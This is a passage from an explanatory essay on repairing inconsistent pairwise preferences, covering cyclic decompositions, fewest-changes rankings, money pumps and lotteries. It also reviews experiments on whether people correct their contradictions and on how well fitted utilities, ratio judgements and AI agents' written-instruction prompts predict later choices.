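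With three options, the remainder is a pure cycle, which adds the same amount to each of the steps from flat 1 to flat 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. Differences between utilities sum to zero around a loop, so the sum of the log answers, 0.69 + 1.10 + 1.61 = 3.40, must come entirely from the cycle. The cycle therefore adds a third of that sum, 1.13, to each step.

| Comparison | Log of answer | Part from utilities | Cyclic part |
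|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.69 | −0.44 | 1.13 |
| 2 over 3 | 1.10 | −0.04 | 1.13 |
| 3 over 1 | 1.61 | 0.48 | 1.13 |
| Sum of squares | 4.28 | 0.42 | 3.86 |

In the bottom row, the squared sizes of the two parts add up to that of the whole, as in Pythagoras's theorem, because the parts are at right angles. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 1.13 times the sum of the utility differences around the loop, and that sum is zero. The cycle therefore accounts for 3.86/4.28, or 90%, of the squared size of the tenant's answers, compared with 1.5% for the original answers of 2, 3 and 4.

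Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They conclude that no ranking is reasonable if the remainder is large, whereas a small one means that the utilities explain most of the data. The cyclic share equals Barzilai's relative error index.

However, noise alone can produce a high cyclic share when there are many options. Suppose the tenant had no preferences and gave answers with independent normal log errors of equal variance. The utilities account for two of the three dimensions in which the answers can vary, so on average a third of the squared size would be cyclic. For n options the average is (n−2)/n, which is 80% for ten options. With three options, noise produces a share of 90% or more only about 5% of the time, so the tenant's actual answers are unusually cyclic even for noise.

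A high cyclic share can also be harmless. If the tenant finds the flats nearly equal, and each beats the next around the loop by a factor of only 1.1, the answers are 100% cyclic, but the consistency ratio is below 0.01. We also can't tell from the share what caused the cycle, which could be a single slip. If the tenant meant that flat 1 was five times as good as flat 3 but ticked the wrong side of the scale, the intended answers of 2, 3 and 5 would be only 0.3% cyclic.

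When comparisons are missing, the remainder splits into two parts. One comes from inconsistent triads, and the other, which Jiang and colleagues call harmonic, comes from longer loops in which every complete triad is consistent. For example, if someone compares four options only in a ring, there are no complete triads, so the whole remainder is harmonic.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the inconsistency lies in triads, the ranking is reliable on a coarse scale but not a fine one. Food lovers may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer the second group to the first. But a complete table never has a harmonic part, even if the worst option beats the best, so the lack of one in a complete table is no evidence that the coarse ranking is right. This matters because many large tables are nearly complete. In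 the Netflix data that Jiang and colleagues discuss, viewers had rated fewer than 1% of the possible films, but fewer than 0.22% of pairs of films lacked a comparison. To see whether the inconsistency is confined to similar options, the analyst should look at which pairs have large misfits.

### The ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons

An analyst who trusts only the direction of each answer can look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. For the tenant's cycle, three rankings contradict only one answer each: 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. The analyst could break the tie by giving up the weakest preference, flat 1 over flat 2, which leaves 2-3-1.

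niplav, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, studies this method for preferences that may also be incomplete. Each option is a point, and an arrow from one point to another represents a preference. The method looks for the complete ranking that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows.

A computer could check every ranking, but ten options have 3.6 million rankings and twenty have more than two billion billion. The problem is hard because one preference can belong to many cycles, so whether it is worth reversing depends on which others the analyst reverses. The number of rankings alone doesn't make it hard, since a computer can quickly sort the same number of options when the preferences are consistent.

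Finding the ranking with the fewest changes is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems, including many in scheduling and routing, that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. niplav proves this using Slater's problem, which was already known to be NP-hard. In Slater's problem, there is exactly one arrow between every two options, and the goal is to find the ranking that reverses the fewest arrows. Reversing an arrow means removing one and adding another, which counts as two changes. The ranking with the fewest changes therefore also has the fewest reversals, so a fast way to find it would solve Slater's problem too. Checking every ranking is still easy for a handful of flats.

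Ties between rankings are a more serious problem for small decisions. In the early draft *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav found that patterns of arrows among four options averaged 3.4 equally close rankings. The average rose with the number of options in the cases checked, and niplav conjectures that it grows without limit.

Repairing a person's preferences can lose parts that were already consistent. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general. niplav shows that no short list of rankings can always preserve every such part. Take ten cycles of three options each, ordered so that every option in a higher cycle is preferred to every option in a lower one. A consistent part can contain only one preference from each cycle, so there are 3^10 of the largest possible parts. A ranking can keep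 only two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2^10 of these parts. Preserving them all therefore takes at least 1.5^10 rankings, which rounds up to 58.

Another reasonable requirement is that if someone prefers every option in one group to every option in another, the repaired ranking should place the whole first group above the second. niplav proves that the fewest-changes method always meets this requirement. Least squares is much faster, and niplav conjectures that it also meets the requirement when all preferences count equally. niplav found no exceptions among patterns with up to five options or in random samples with up to 13. Least squares can fail when strengths differ, as in the earlier example, where the tenant preferred flat 1 to both other flats but least squares put flat 2 first.

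### Repairing preferences between gambles

Preferences between gambles can be inconsistent even when they contain no cycle. Expected utility also requires independence: mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, should not change which one a person prefers. The Allais paradox is the classic violation. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice requires

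0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million),

and the second requires the opposite.

niplav tries two ways of representing such preferences, and both stall. One gives each arrow between two prizes a number for the strength of the preference. The Hodge decomposition then yields a utility for each prize, and these determine the value of every gamble. But the arrows can't record all the contradictions. Suppose someone prefers a 75% chance of prize A, with prize B otherwise, to a 25% chance, but prefers a 30% chance of A to a 70% chance. The first preference implies that A is better than B, and the second that B is better than A. Drawing an arrow in each direction would show that there is a conflict, but not which gambles cause it.

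The other representation lists the person's preference between each pair of gambles. It can express any inconsistency, but the list is infinite and may have no shorter description. niplav found no method for turning such a list into consistent preferences.

An analyst usually has only a finite list of answers, and can use Wu and colleagues' error budgets to find the utilities that contradict those answers as little as possible. The result may still be unsatisfactory. In the Allais case, the smallest repair gives $1 million ten-elevenths of the utility of $5 million. The person is then indifferent in both choices, so the repair removes the contradiction by discarding both preferences. Yet someone who dislikes complicated gambles, as in Dong and Mononen's model, may have made neither choice by mistake.

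### Rules that produce cycles

Some cycles recur every time because they follow from the rule a person uses. Carpitella, Kratochvíl and Pištěk (2024), in *Multi-criteria decision making beyond consistency*, give an example based on intransitive dice, which are sets of dice where each one tends to beat the next in a circle. A fund manager chooses between three independent assets, each with an average return of 3%:

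| Asset | Possible returns |
|---|---|
| D | 9% with probability 1/3, otherwise 0% |
| E | −1% with probability 1/3, otherwise 5% |
| F | 3% for certain |

The manager prefers whichever asset is more likely to have the higher return. D beats E if D returns 9%, or if D returns 0% and E returns −1%, so the probability that D beats E is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. E beats F and F beats D, each with probability 2/3. The manager therefore prefers D to E, E to F and F to D, without making any calculation errors.

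Real people may also form such cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed pairs of lotteries on this principle. They found apparent cycles even after allowing for the possibility that people with transitive preferences sometimes chose at random. However, the participants' choices did not fit the simple rule of always picking the lottery more likely to win.

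Whether the manager's cycle is reasonable depends on what the manager gains by winning. If the manager earns a bonus for outperforming a rival, the chance of winning is what matters, and the right choice depends on what the rival holds. Against a rival who holds E, D wins with probability 5/9 and F with probability 1/3, so the manager should prefer D to F. Ranking the assets by their probability of beating E can't produce a cycle, because each asset gets a single number. If the manager instead keeps the returns, how often one asset beats another doesn't matter, and any utility function for money gives a transitive ranking. The cycle appears only when the analyst puts contests against different opponents into one table, as if each asset had one fixed value.

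Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, argues that preferences that break the usual rules often make intuitive sense. Having several criteria is one way this can happen, as Jiang and colleagues also point out. Suppose the tenant ranks the flats as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Location | 2 | 3 | 1 |
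| Light | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Flat 1 is better than flat 2 on rent and light, flat 2 is better than flat 3 on rent and location, and flat 3 is better than flat 1 on location and light. If a tenant prefers whichever of two flats is better on more criteria, their preferences form a cycle. This has the same structure as Condorcet's voting paradox, with one person's criteria in place of voters.

A tenant who weighs several criteria consistently won't produce a cycle. Carpitella and colleagues show that if the comparison matrix for each criterion is consistent, so is their weighted geometric mean. The tenant therefore gets a cycle only by counting criteria without weighing them, or by weighing them differently in different comparisons. Counting is understandable if the tenant has no idea how much extra rent a lighter flat is worth, but then the cycle mostly shows that the tenant hasn't settled how to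 trade one criterion against another.

### Conflict forced into an answer

People can also produce cycles when a questionnaire requires an answer they don't have. Suppose a tenant can't decide between flats 1 and 2, and would still be undecided if the rent on flat 1 rose by €20. The tenant clearly prefers flat 1 at the lower rent. If the tenant tosses a coin for each of the other two comparisons, there is a one in four chance that the tosses will favour the dearer flat 1 over flat 2, and flat 2 over the cheaper flat 1. The answers then form a cycle, although the tenant has only one definite preference.

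Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who judge options by several priorities at once. They study how people want an automated rule to make decisions, such as whom a runaway trolley should spare. One person may want to save as many people as possible and also to save family members. For each comparison, the model adds up the weighted evidence for each side separately. Let s₊ be the evidence for the first option and s₋ the evidence for the second. The person is indifferent if s₊ + s₋ is below a threshold τ_r, and conflicted if the total is at least τ_r but

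|s₊ − s₋| < τ_κ (s₊ + s₋),

where τ_κ is a second threshold. Otherwise the person has a clear preference.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.25. If s₊ is 0.40 and s₋ is 0.35, the total is 0.75 and the difference is only 0.05, so the person is conflicted. If the scores are 0.04 and 0.035, the total is only 0.075, so the person is indifferent. The first case is like a choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers, and the second is like a choice between a plastic bag and an old sandwich. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it would predict a nearly even split in both cases.

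Conflict alone doesn't create a cycle in this model, because the differences s₊ − s₋ usually behave like differences in utility. The exception is a priority that concerns the whole set of decisions, such as fairness. Suppose a rule must give something to person a or person b in each of two cases, and a respondent wants a to receive slightly more than half overall. When asked about either case without knowing what happens in the other, the respondent may favour a. A standard analysis would conclude that a should receive both, which is nearly the worst outcome by the respondent's own standard. Flanigan and Si note that such priorities can also produce cyclic answers. The problem here is that the question omits something the answer depends on.

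Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews about who should receive a donated kidney and found signs of indecision in 18, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort at having to choose. They then simulated people with five priorities who had to give a definite answer even when conflicted or indifferent. When undecided, these simulated people tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured whoever was most like themselves. The weights estimated from their answers were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on these weights lost at most 2.6% of the utility at stake on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst case.

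Letting people report indecision helped considerably. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale that runs to 2, compared with 0.16 for simulated people who had to choose but whose answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Asking them to distinguish conflict from indifference barely changed the speed of learning, but an adviser would still want to know which it was, because a small discount should settle the matter for a tenant who is indifferent but not for one who is torn. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, whereas real people might use the option to avoid thinking.

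### Money pumps and the replies to them

The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that they can cost money, as they did for the stamp collector who paid to swap stamps in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses arguments of this kind to defend each axiom of expected utility. In the version for cycles, the person has to pay only for the last trade.

Someone who foresees the trades could refuse the first one, but the tenant's landlord could design a different series of offers that exploits foresight. On Monday the tenant can reserve flat 1 for a €50 fee or wait. On Tuesday they can take flat 2 without a fee or wait. On Wednesday they can take either flat 3 or flat 1 without a fee. The tenant reasons backwards. On Wednesday they would take flat 3, because they prefer it to flat 1. On Tuesday they would therefore take flat 2, because they prefer it to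 flat 3. So on Monday they are choosing between flat 1 with the fee and flat 2, and they pay the €50 because they prefer flat 1 even with the fee. They could have had flat 1 without the fee by waiting until Wednesday.

This argument assumes that the tenant can't make a plan and keep to it. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that such assumptions are very restrictive, but adds that this doesn't make cyclic preferences acceptable. A tenant who decided on Monday to wait for the free flat 1, and did so, would lose nothing. But on Wednesday that tenant would have to turn down flat 3, which they prefer. The plan works only because the tenant stops acting on one of the preferences in the cycle.

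Few landlords would also know their tenants' preferences well enough to make these offers. A commenter on *A confusion about preference orderings* accepts that the argument depends on substantive assumptions if its purpose is purely practical. The more lasting problem with cyclic preferences is that whichever flat the tenant picks, they prefer another one that was available.

Money pumps are less relevant to the other explanations for cyclic answers. Gustafsson (2010) points out in *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences* that the standard pump works only on cycles of strict preference. The coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar has intransitive preferences but no such cycle, so a different argument is needed. Someone who tossed a coin because they were torn may refuse to pay for any swap. Even when the argument succeeds, it doesn't help the tenant decide which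 of the three preferences to give up.

### What to report instead of a ranking

An analyst who doesn't want to force a cycle into a ranking can recommend a lottery over the options. Carpitella and colleagues look for probabilities such that no single option beats the lottery on average. Let x_ij be the log of the answer for option i over option j, and let m_j be the probability of drawing option j. The condition is

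x_i1 m_1 + x_i2 m_2 + … + x_in m_n ≤ 0 for every option i.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists, however inconsistent the answers are. If there are several, Carpitella and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability most evenly.

For a cycle of three, the probability of each option is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. The tenant's lottery therefore picks flat 1 with probability 1.10/3.40, or 32%, flat 2 with probability 47% and flat 3 with probability 20%. As a check, flat 1's average advantage from beating flat 2 is 0.47 × 0.69 = 0.33, which cancels its average disadvantage from losing to flat 3, 0.20 × 1.61 = 0.33.

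Carpitella and colleagues also turn the lottery into weights by comparing each option with it. The three results differ sharply:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean weights | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Probabilities in the lottery | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Weights based on the lottery | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Flat 3 is first by one method and last by the other two, which is a good reason not to report any of these as the tenant's ranking. The choice of method matters less when the comparisons are less inconsistent. In 50,000 random matrices for five options, Carpitella and colleagues' weights and the eigenvector gave the same best option more than 95% of the time when the consistency ratio was at most 0.1, but only about 58% of the time when it was near 1. Their weights can also ignore some of the comparisons. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always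 selects it, and the weights then depend only on the comparisons with that option. For the tenant's original answers of 2, 3 and 4, the weights make flat 2 twice as good as flat 3, whatever the tenant said about that pair.

For the fund manager, the lottery draws D or E with probability 3/7 each and F with probability 1/7. Carpitella and colleagues conclude that a manager with €7 million should put €3 million each into D and E and €1 million into F, but they confuse drawing one asset at random with owning some of each. The mixed portfolio returns less than 3% whenever D returns nothing, so F alone beats it with probability 2/3.

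A lottery makes most sense when the choice recurs, or when an opponent could exploit a predictable choice, as in rock, paper, scissors. It can also represent a group whose majority preferences form a cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of training language models directly on pairwise preferences between responses, without first reducing them to one score per response. A lottery is less useful to a tenant who needs one home for several years, because after drawing flat 3 the tenant would still rather have flat 2.

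A partial order is often more useful, because it reports the comparisons that the cycle doesn't affect. Suppose the tenant also considers flat 4 and prefers each of the other three to it. The analyst can report that flats 1, 2 and 3 are all better than flat 4, without ranking those three against one another. With more options, the analyst puts two options in the same group if a chain of preferences leads from each to the other. If the tenant has compared every pair and has no ties, the groups form a ranking, and a computer can find them quickly even when the ranking of options with the fewest contradictions would take too long to find.

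However, one wrong answer can merge all the groups. If the tenant mistakenly says that flat 4 is better than flat 1, the answers form a cycle from flat 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1, and the partial order disappears. The analyst should therefore ask the tenant to confirm any answer that creates a cycle before deciding that the flats can't be ranked.

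## How well do fitted utilities match what people say and do?

Researchers know the true utilities of simulated people, but they have to test utilities fitted to real people indirectly. They ask people whether they stand by the answers an analyst would correct, or check whether the utilities predict choices that were not used to estimate them.

### Do people want to correct their own contradictions?

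Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, to review their inconsistent choices between gambles. Each participant first saw general rules, such as transitivity, and decided whether to let each rule choose for them or choose for themselves. These decisions could affect their pay. They then chose between gambles that earlier research had found likely to produce violations. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had adopted, a screen showed them the conflict. They could change their choices, drop the rule or leave both alone.

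On average, about 85% of participants adopted a given rule and about 10% adopted its opposite. The opposite of transitivity, for example, is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. But people who wanted to follow a rule did not follow it more often. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't adopted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

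| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when a question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a change to a part that both gambles share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Ignore a third gamble mixed equally into both | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
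| Prefer the gamble more likely to exceed any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The transitivity result supports treating intransitive answers as errors, since people usually corrected them when they had the chance. But with only 41 conflicts, the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. People may also change their choices just because a screen tells them they have broken a rule.

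Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to check whether people revised their choices to fit each rule more often than to fit its opposite. They found clear evidence of this only for transitivity and for the rule about picking from three options and then two. In a new online experiment with 451 people, they confirmed the result for the latter rule, though the effect was smaller.

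People changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with the rule about repeated questions and in 43% of conflicts with its opposite, but there were only seven conflicts with the opposite, so the lack of clear evidence for this rule doesn't mean much. There is better evidence that people don't favour the rule about mixing in a third gamble over its opposite. This rule is the independence condition, which choices in the Allais paradox violate. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up with 500 people, participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the rule and 31% of conflicts with its opposite.

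An analyst therefore has some reason to suspect a mistake when a tenant's answers form a cycle, but much less reason when the tenant makes the Allais choices. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. Alternatively, people may understand independence and reject it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a few experiments have tried to distinguish mistakes from intentional violations.

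### Removing contradictions automatically

Analysts can't always go back to the person, so some use an algorithm to remove the contradictions. Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested whether people like the result. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, 18 students ranked cars using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, and an algorithm then removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking. Most students said removing intransitivities did not make the result represent their preferences better.

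Random errors would explain this result, because the algorithm could not identify which answers were wrong. The result might also mean that the intransitivities were part of what the students wanted.

The sample was also small. If each of the 18 students had tossed a coin to decide whether the new ranking was better, a majority would have said no about 41% of the time. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that automatic repair helps, but it can't show whether the students would have corrected the same answers themselves.

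Other researchers have asked whether people accept the results of the Analytic Hierarchy Process in general. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, Huizingh and Vrolijk found in 1997 that people choosing a room to rent were more satisfied with the method's recommendation than with a random one, though beating a random recommendation is a weak test. In 2011, Ishizaka and colleagues compared the method's ranking with the rankings participants gave before the comparisons, after them, and after seeing the method's result. The rankings were similar, which suggests that fitted weights at least capture the order people would give if asked directly.

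### Judgements that differ by orders of magnitude

The tenant's direct and indirect answers differ by a factor of 1.5, but judgements about less familiar things can differ by much more. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers to compare 15 documents. All six belonged to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The documents ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours using a web tool to enter how many times as valuable one document was as another.

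One evaluator, Misha Yagudin, judged document M to be twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. These answers imply that M is 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly, he answered 33. Another, Gavin Leech, took particular care to be consistent, yet his answers implied that two documents differed in value by a factor of 10 on one calculation and 50,000 on another.

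If the four judgements in Yagudin's example had independent errors of the same typical size, each would typically be off by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 1.26 for the tenant. This is a rough estimate from a single striking example. Even an error this large is small relative to the range of values the researchers gave the documents. On average, they rated the most valuable document 7.6 orders of magnitude above the least valuable, while 33 and 400 differ by about one order of magnitude. The six researchers also ranked the documents in fairly similar orders.

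The data can't show whether anyone's preferences formed a cycle, because the tool sorts the documents during the comparisons in a way that prevents cycles. Sorting also limits the questions to 45 of the 105 possible. No pair is presented in both directions, so the data can't show whether the two answers would disagree.

To merge one person's answers, Sempere gave a reference document a value of 1. For each other document, the method finds every chain of comparisons that leads steadily up or steadily down to the reference, multiplies the ratios along each chain, and takes the geometric mean of the results. If three chains imply that a document is worth 60, 20 and 25, its merged value is 31. A weakness is that a long chain of uncertain judgements counts as much as one direct comparison. A commenter proposed using least squares on the logarithms of the ratios instead, which gives long chains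 less influence.

Sempere then took the geometric mean across the six researchers, which makes sense if they were all trying to estimate the same quantity and differed only by random error. This is doubtful, because some participants were unsure what "value" meant and may have answered different questions. Some extreme ratios were also deliberate. One commenter defended a ratio of 100 billion between two works as the product of 100,000 times as many readers, an issue 1,000 times as important and 1,000 times as many new ideas.

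Averaging also gives the most influence to whoever uses the widest range of numbers. Leech's values covered 12.6 orders of magnitude, while those of another researcher, Fin Moorhouse, covered only 5.1, so Leech's opinions moved the average about two and a half times as much. Joint estimation of choices and statements uses a scale factor to prevent this. Another commenter suggested a similar correction, dividing each researcher's scores by the standard deviation of those scores.

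Repeating the questions would help separate random error from lasting disagreement. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, which introduced the tool, reports that two runs on the same documents produced fairly different ratios. It concludes that it might be useful to have the same person answer again at different times.

### Do ratio judgements predict choices?

Marketing researchers usually estimate what consumers want from choices between hypothetical products. *An Empirical Comparison of CBC and AHP for Measuring Consumer Preferences* (Meißner and Decker, 2009) compared this approach with ratio judgements in an online survey about single-cup coffee brewers. One group of 61 people made 37 pairwise comparisons of features such as price, material and brand. Another group of 58 made 13 choices, each between three brewers and buying none. Both groups then chose from two further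 sets of three brewers, and the researchers tried to predict these choices from the fitted utilities.

| | Ratio judgements | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choices predicted correctly | 68.0% | 69.8% |
| Average error in predicted share of each brewer | 1.6 points | 6.3 points |
| People for whom a lower price had higher utility, as expected | 77% | 48% |

Both methods predicted about two thirds of the choices, compared with one third for random guessing. The lack of a significant difference between them is encouraging for ratio judgements, because the test resembled the questions the choice group had already answered.

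People's inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be. Participants saw one test question twice, and about 77% gave the same answer both times. If people choose the brewer they prefer with probability π and otherwise slip, their answers to a repeated question with two options agree with probability π² + (1 − π)². Agreement of 77% implies that π is about 0.87, and allowing for the third brewer barely changes this. Even perfect utilities would then predict only about 87% of choices, so random slips account for roughly 13 of the 31 percentage points by which the predictions fell short. The rest must come from errors in the utilities, unless people remembered their first answer and so seemed more consistent than they were.

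The difference in predicted shares was significant, but it rests on only two questions. When a method is wrong about almost a third of about 60 people, its predicted shares will usually be off by around five points, even if the mistakes are equally likely to favour any brewer. The 6.3-point error is close to this. In the case of the 1.6-point error, the individual mistakes almost cancelled out, probably partly by luck.

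Meißner and Decker reviewed earlier comparisons of ratio judgements with conjoint analysis, the family of methods that infers utilities from people's evaluations of whole products. Ratio judgements did better in both studies of products with more than six attributes. For simpler products, ratio judgements did better in some studies and conjoint analysis did better in others.

In *Analytical Hierarchy Process Versus the Choice Experiments*, Kallas, Lambarraa and Gil asked the same people for judgements and choices. In December 2008, 50 restaurateurs in Catalonia judged the importance of the origin, format and brand of rabbit meat. They also made nine choices, each between two kinds of rabbit meat at different prices and buying neither. The two methods gave the same rank to only five of the nine features.

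The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so they agree more closely than a count of exact matches suggests. One of the largest differences is for boneless meat, which came fifth in the ratio judgements but eighth in the choices. This is partly because the method multiplies the weight of each format by the weight of format as a whole. Restaurateurs considered format important, so even the format they liked least got a fairly high score.

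Meißner and Decker avoid this problem by making the weights within each attribute sum to zero. Doing the same with the rabbit data moves boneless meat from fifth place to last and raises the correlation to 0.90, although the number of exact matches falls to three. Catalan origin then ranks first and whole rabbits second under both methods. But Kallas and colleagues did not test whether either set of utilities predicted further choices, and they left price out of the ratio judgements.

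### When the model is wrong

People can also seem inconsistent because the analyst has assumed the wrong kind of utility function. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked people in Israel how they would ideally divide a public budget, then had them choose between pairs of other budgets. Theorists often assume that people prefer whichever budget is closer to their ideal, but they disagree about how to measure closeness. Suppose someone's ideal is to give three issues 50%, 30% and 20% of the budget:

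| Alternative budget | Sum of deviations | Sum of squared deviations | Lowest ratio to the ideal amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | **18** | 162 | 0.82 |
| 43, 40, 17 | 20 | **158** | 0.85 |
| 43, 26, 31 | 22 | 186 | **0.86** |

Each measure favours a different budget, as the bold figures show. The researchers tested five such models in ten polls. Each poll compared two models, using ten pairs of budgets chosen because the models disagreed strongly about them. A person's answers to a poll consistently fitted one of the two models in 41.8% of cases. The figure would probably be higher for ordinary pairs of budgets, about which the models often agree.

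Someone answering at random would fit one of the two models on all ten questions only 0.2% of the time, so the models describe many people. But occasional slips can't explain the other cases. If everyone followed one of the two models and slipped on 8.4% of questions, about 42% of people would make no slips and another 38% would make exactly one. In fact, allowing one wrong answer added only 10% of cases. Ignoring answers where the model's utilities for the budgets differed little didn't help much either.

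Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the same kind of participant did well on simpler tests. The researchers had already excluded responses that failed an attention check, more than a third of the total. In one poll, one budget in each pair was at least as close to the person's ideal on every issue and closer on some. Of 87 people, 79 chose the closer budget at least nine times out of ten. In another poll, 69 of 76 people (91%) gave transitive answers about all four sets of three budgets. Random answers would do so about 32% of the time.

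The models failed mainly because people care which issue gains or loses money. The first two measures in the table treat all issues alike, so if either one described a person's preferences, moving the same deviations to different issues would not change that person's choice. Only 8 of 73 people chose consistently with this prediction on all four sets of questions. In a further poll, Amster and colleagues selected 31 people whose ideal budgets gave two issues equal amounts, and asked them ten times which of the two should gain at the other's expense. Thirteen of them favoured the same issue every time.

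Under a model that treats all issues alike, these answers amount to coin tosses, but coin tosses would favour the same issue all ten times only about once in 512 attempts. Even when each issue had its own fixed weight, fewer than 20% of participants were fully consistent with the model.

### Choices and written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent acting for someone learns more from their earlier choices or from their own description of what they want. In their experiment, 267 people in the United States made 13 choices between gambles, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. They then made 13 new choices, which the researchers used to test the predictions of agents built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5.

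| Basis of prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| An expected-utility model fitted to those choices | 75% |

Earlier choices were a better guide than written instructions, but only by three percentage points. Two choices from the more difficult questions were enough to do as well as the instructions. Claude's own descriptions did nearly as well as the choices, so words can convey almost as much as choices can. People apparently find it hard to describe their preferences, although Claude's descriptions were also more than six times as long.

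The expected-utility model predicted as well as any other method, even though it treats every departure from expected utility as random error. Prospect theory, which can explain the Allais paradox, gave similar results. Treating inconsistency as noise therefore did little to reduce accuracy in predicting new choices from only 13 old ones. Higher accuracy was probably possible. If people repeat the same risky choice 75–85% of the time, as the studies cited by Chen and Liu suggest, the formula from the coffee example gives a maximum accuracy of 85–92%.

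Some departures from expected utility may reflect people's preferences rather than random choice. Ellis and Huang counted between zero and four reversals like those in the Allais paradox in each person's first 13 choices. With each additional reversal, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for predictions from instructions and by 2.6 points for predictions from choices. The gap between the two grew from about one point for people with no reversals to about seven for those with four. It should have shrunk if people with more reversals simply chose more randomly, because both accuracies would have moved towards the 50% expected from guessing. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

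Choices gave more accurate predictions than instructions for 46% of people, instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were poor at judging which would work better for them. When asked which kind of information the agent should use, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

The agent with the instructions and the agent with the choices made different predictions in a quarter of cases. Each question had two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. The overall accuracy rates imply that the agent with the choices was right in about 56% of these cases. When the two agreed, they were right about 80% of the time. An analyst with both sources could therefore use disagreement between the agents to decide which predictions to check with the person.

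The researchers also gave a single agent both sources. When the separate predictions conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, although the instructions were slightly less likely to be right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them in 49% of its own conflicts. In joint estimation, an analyst can see and change the weight on each source, but here the weight depended on which language model the researchers used.
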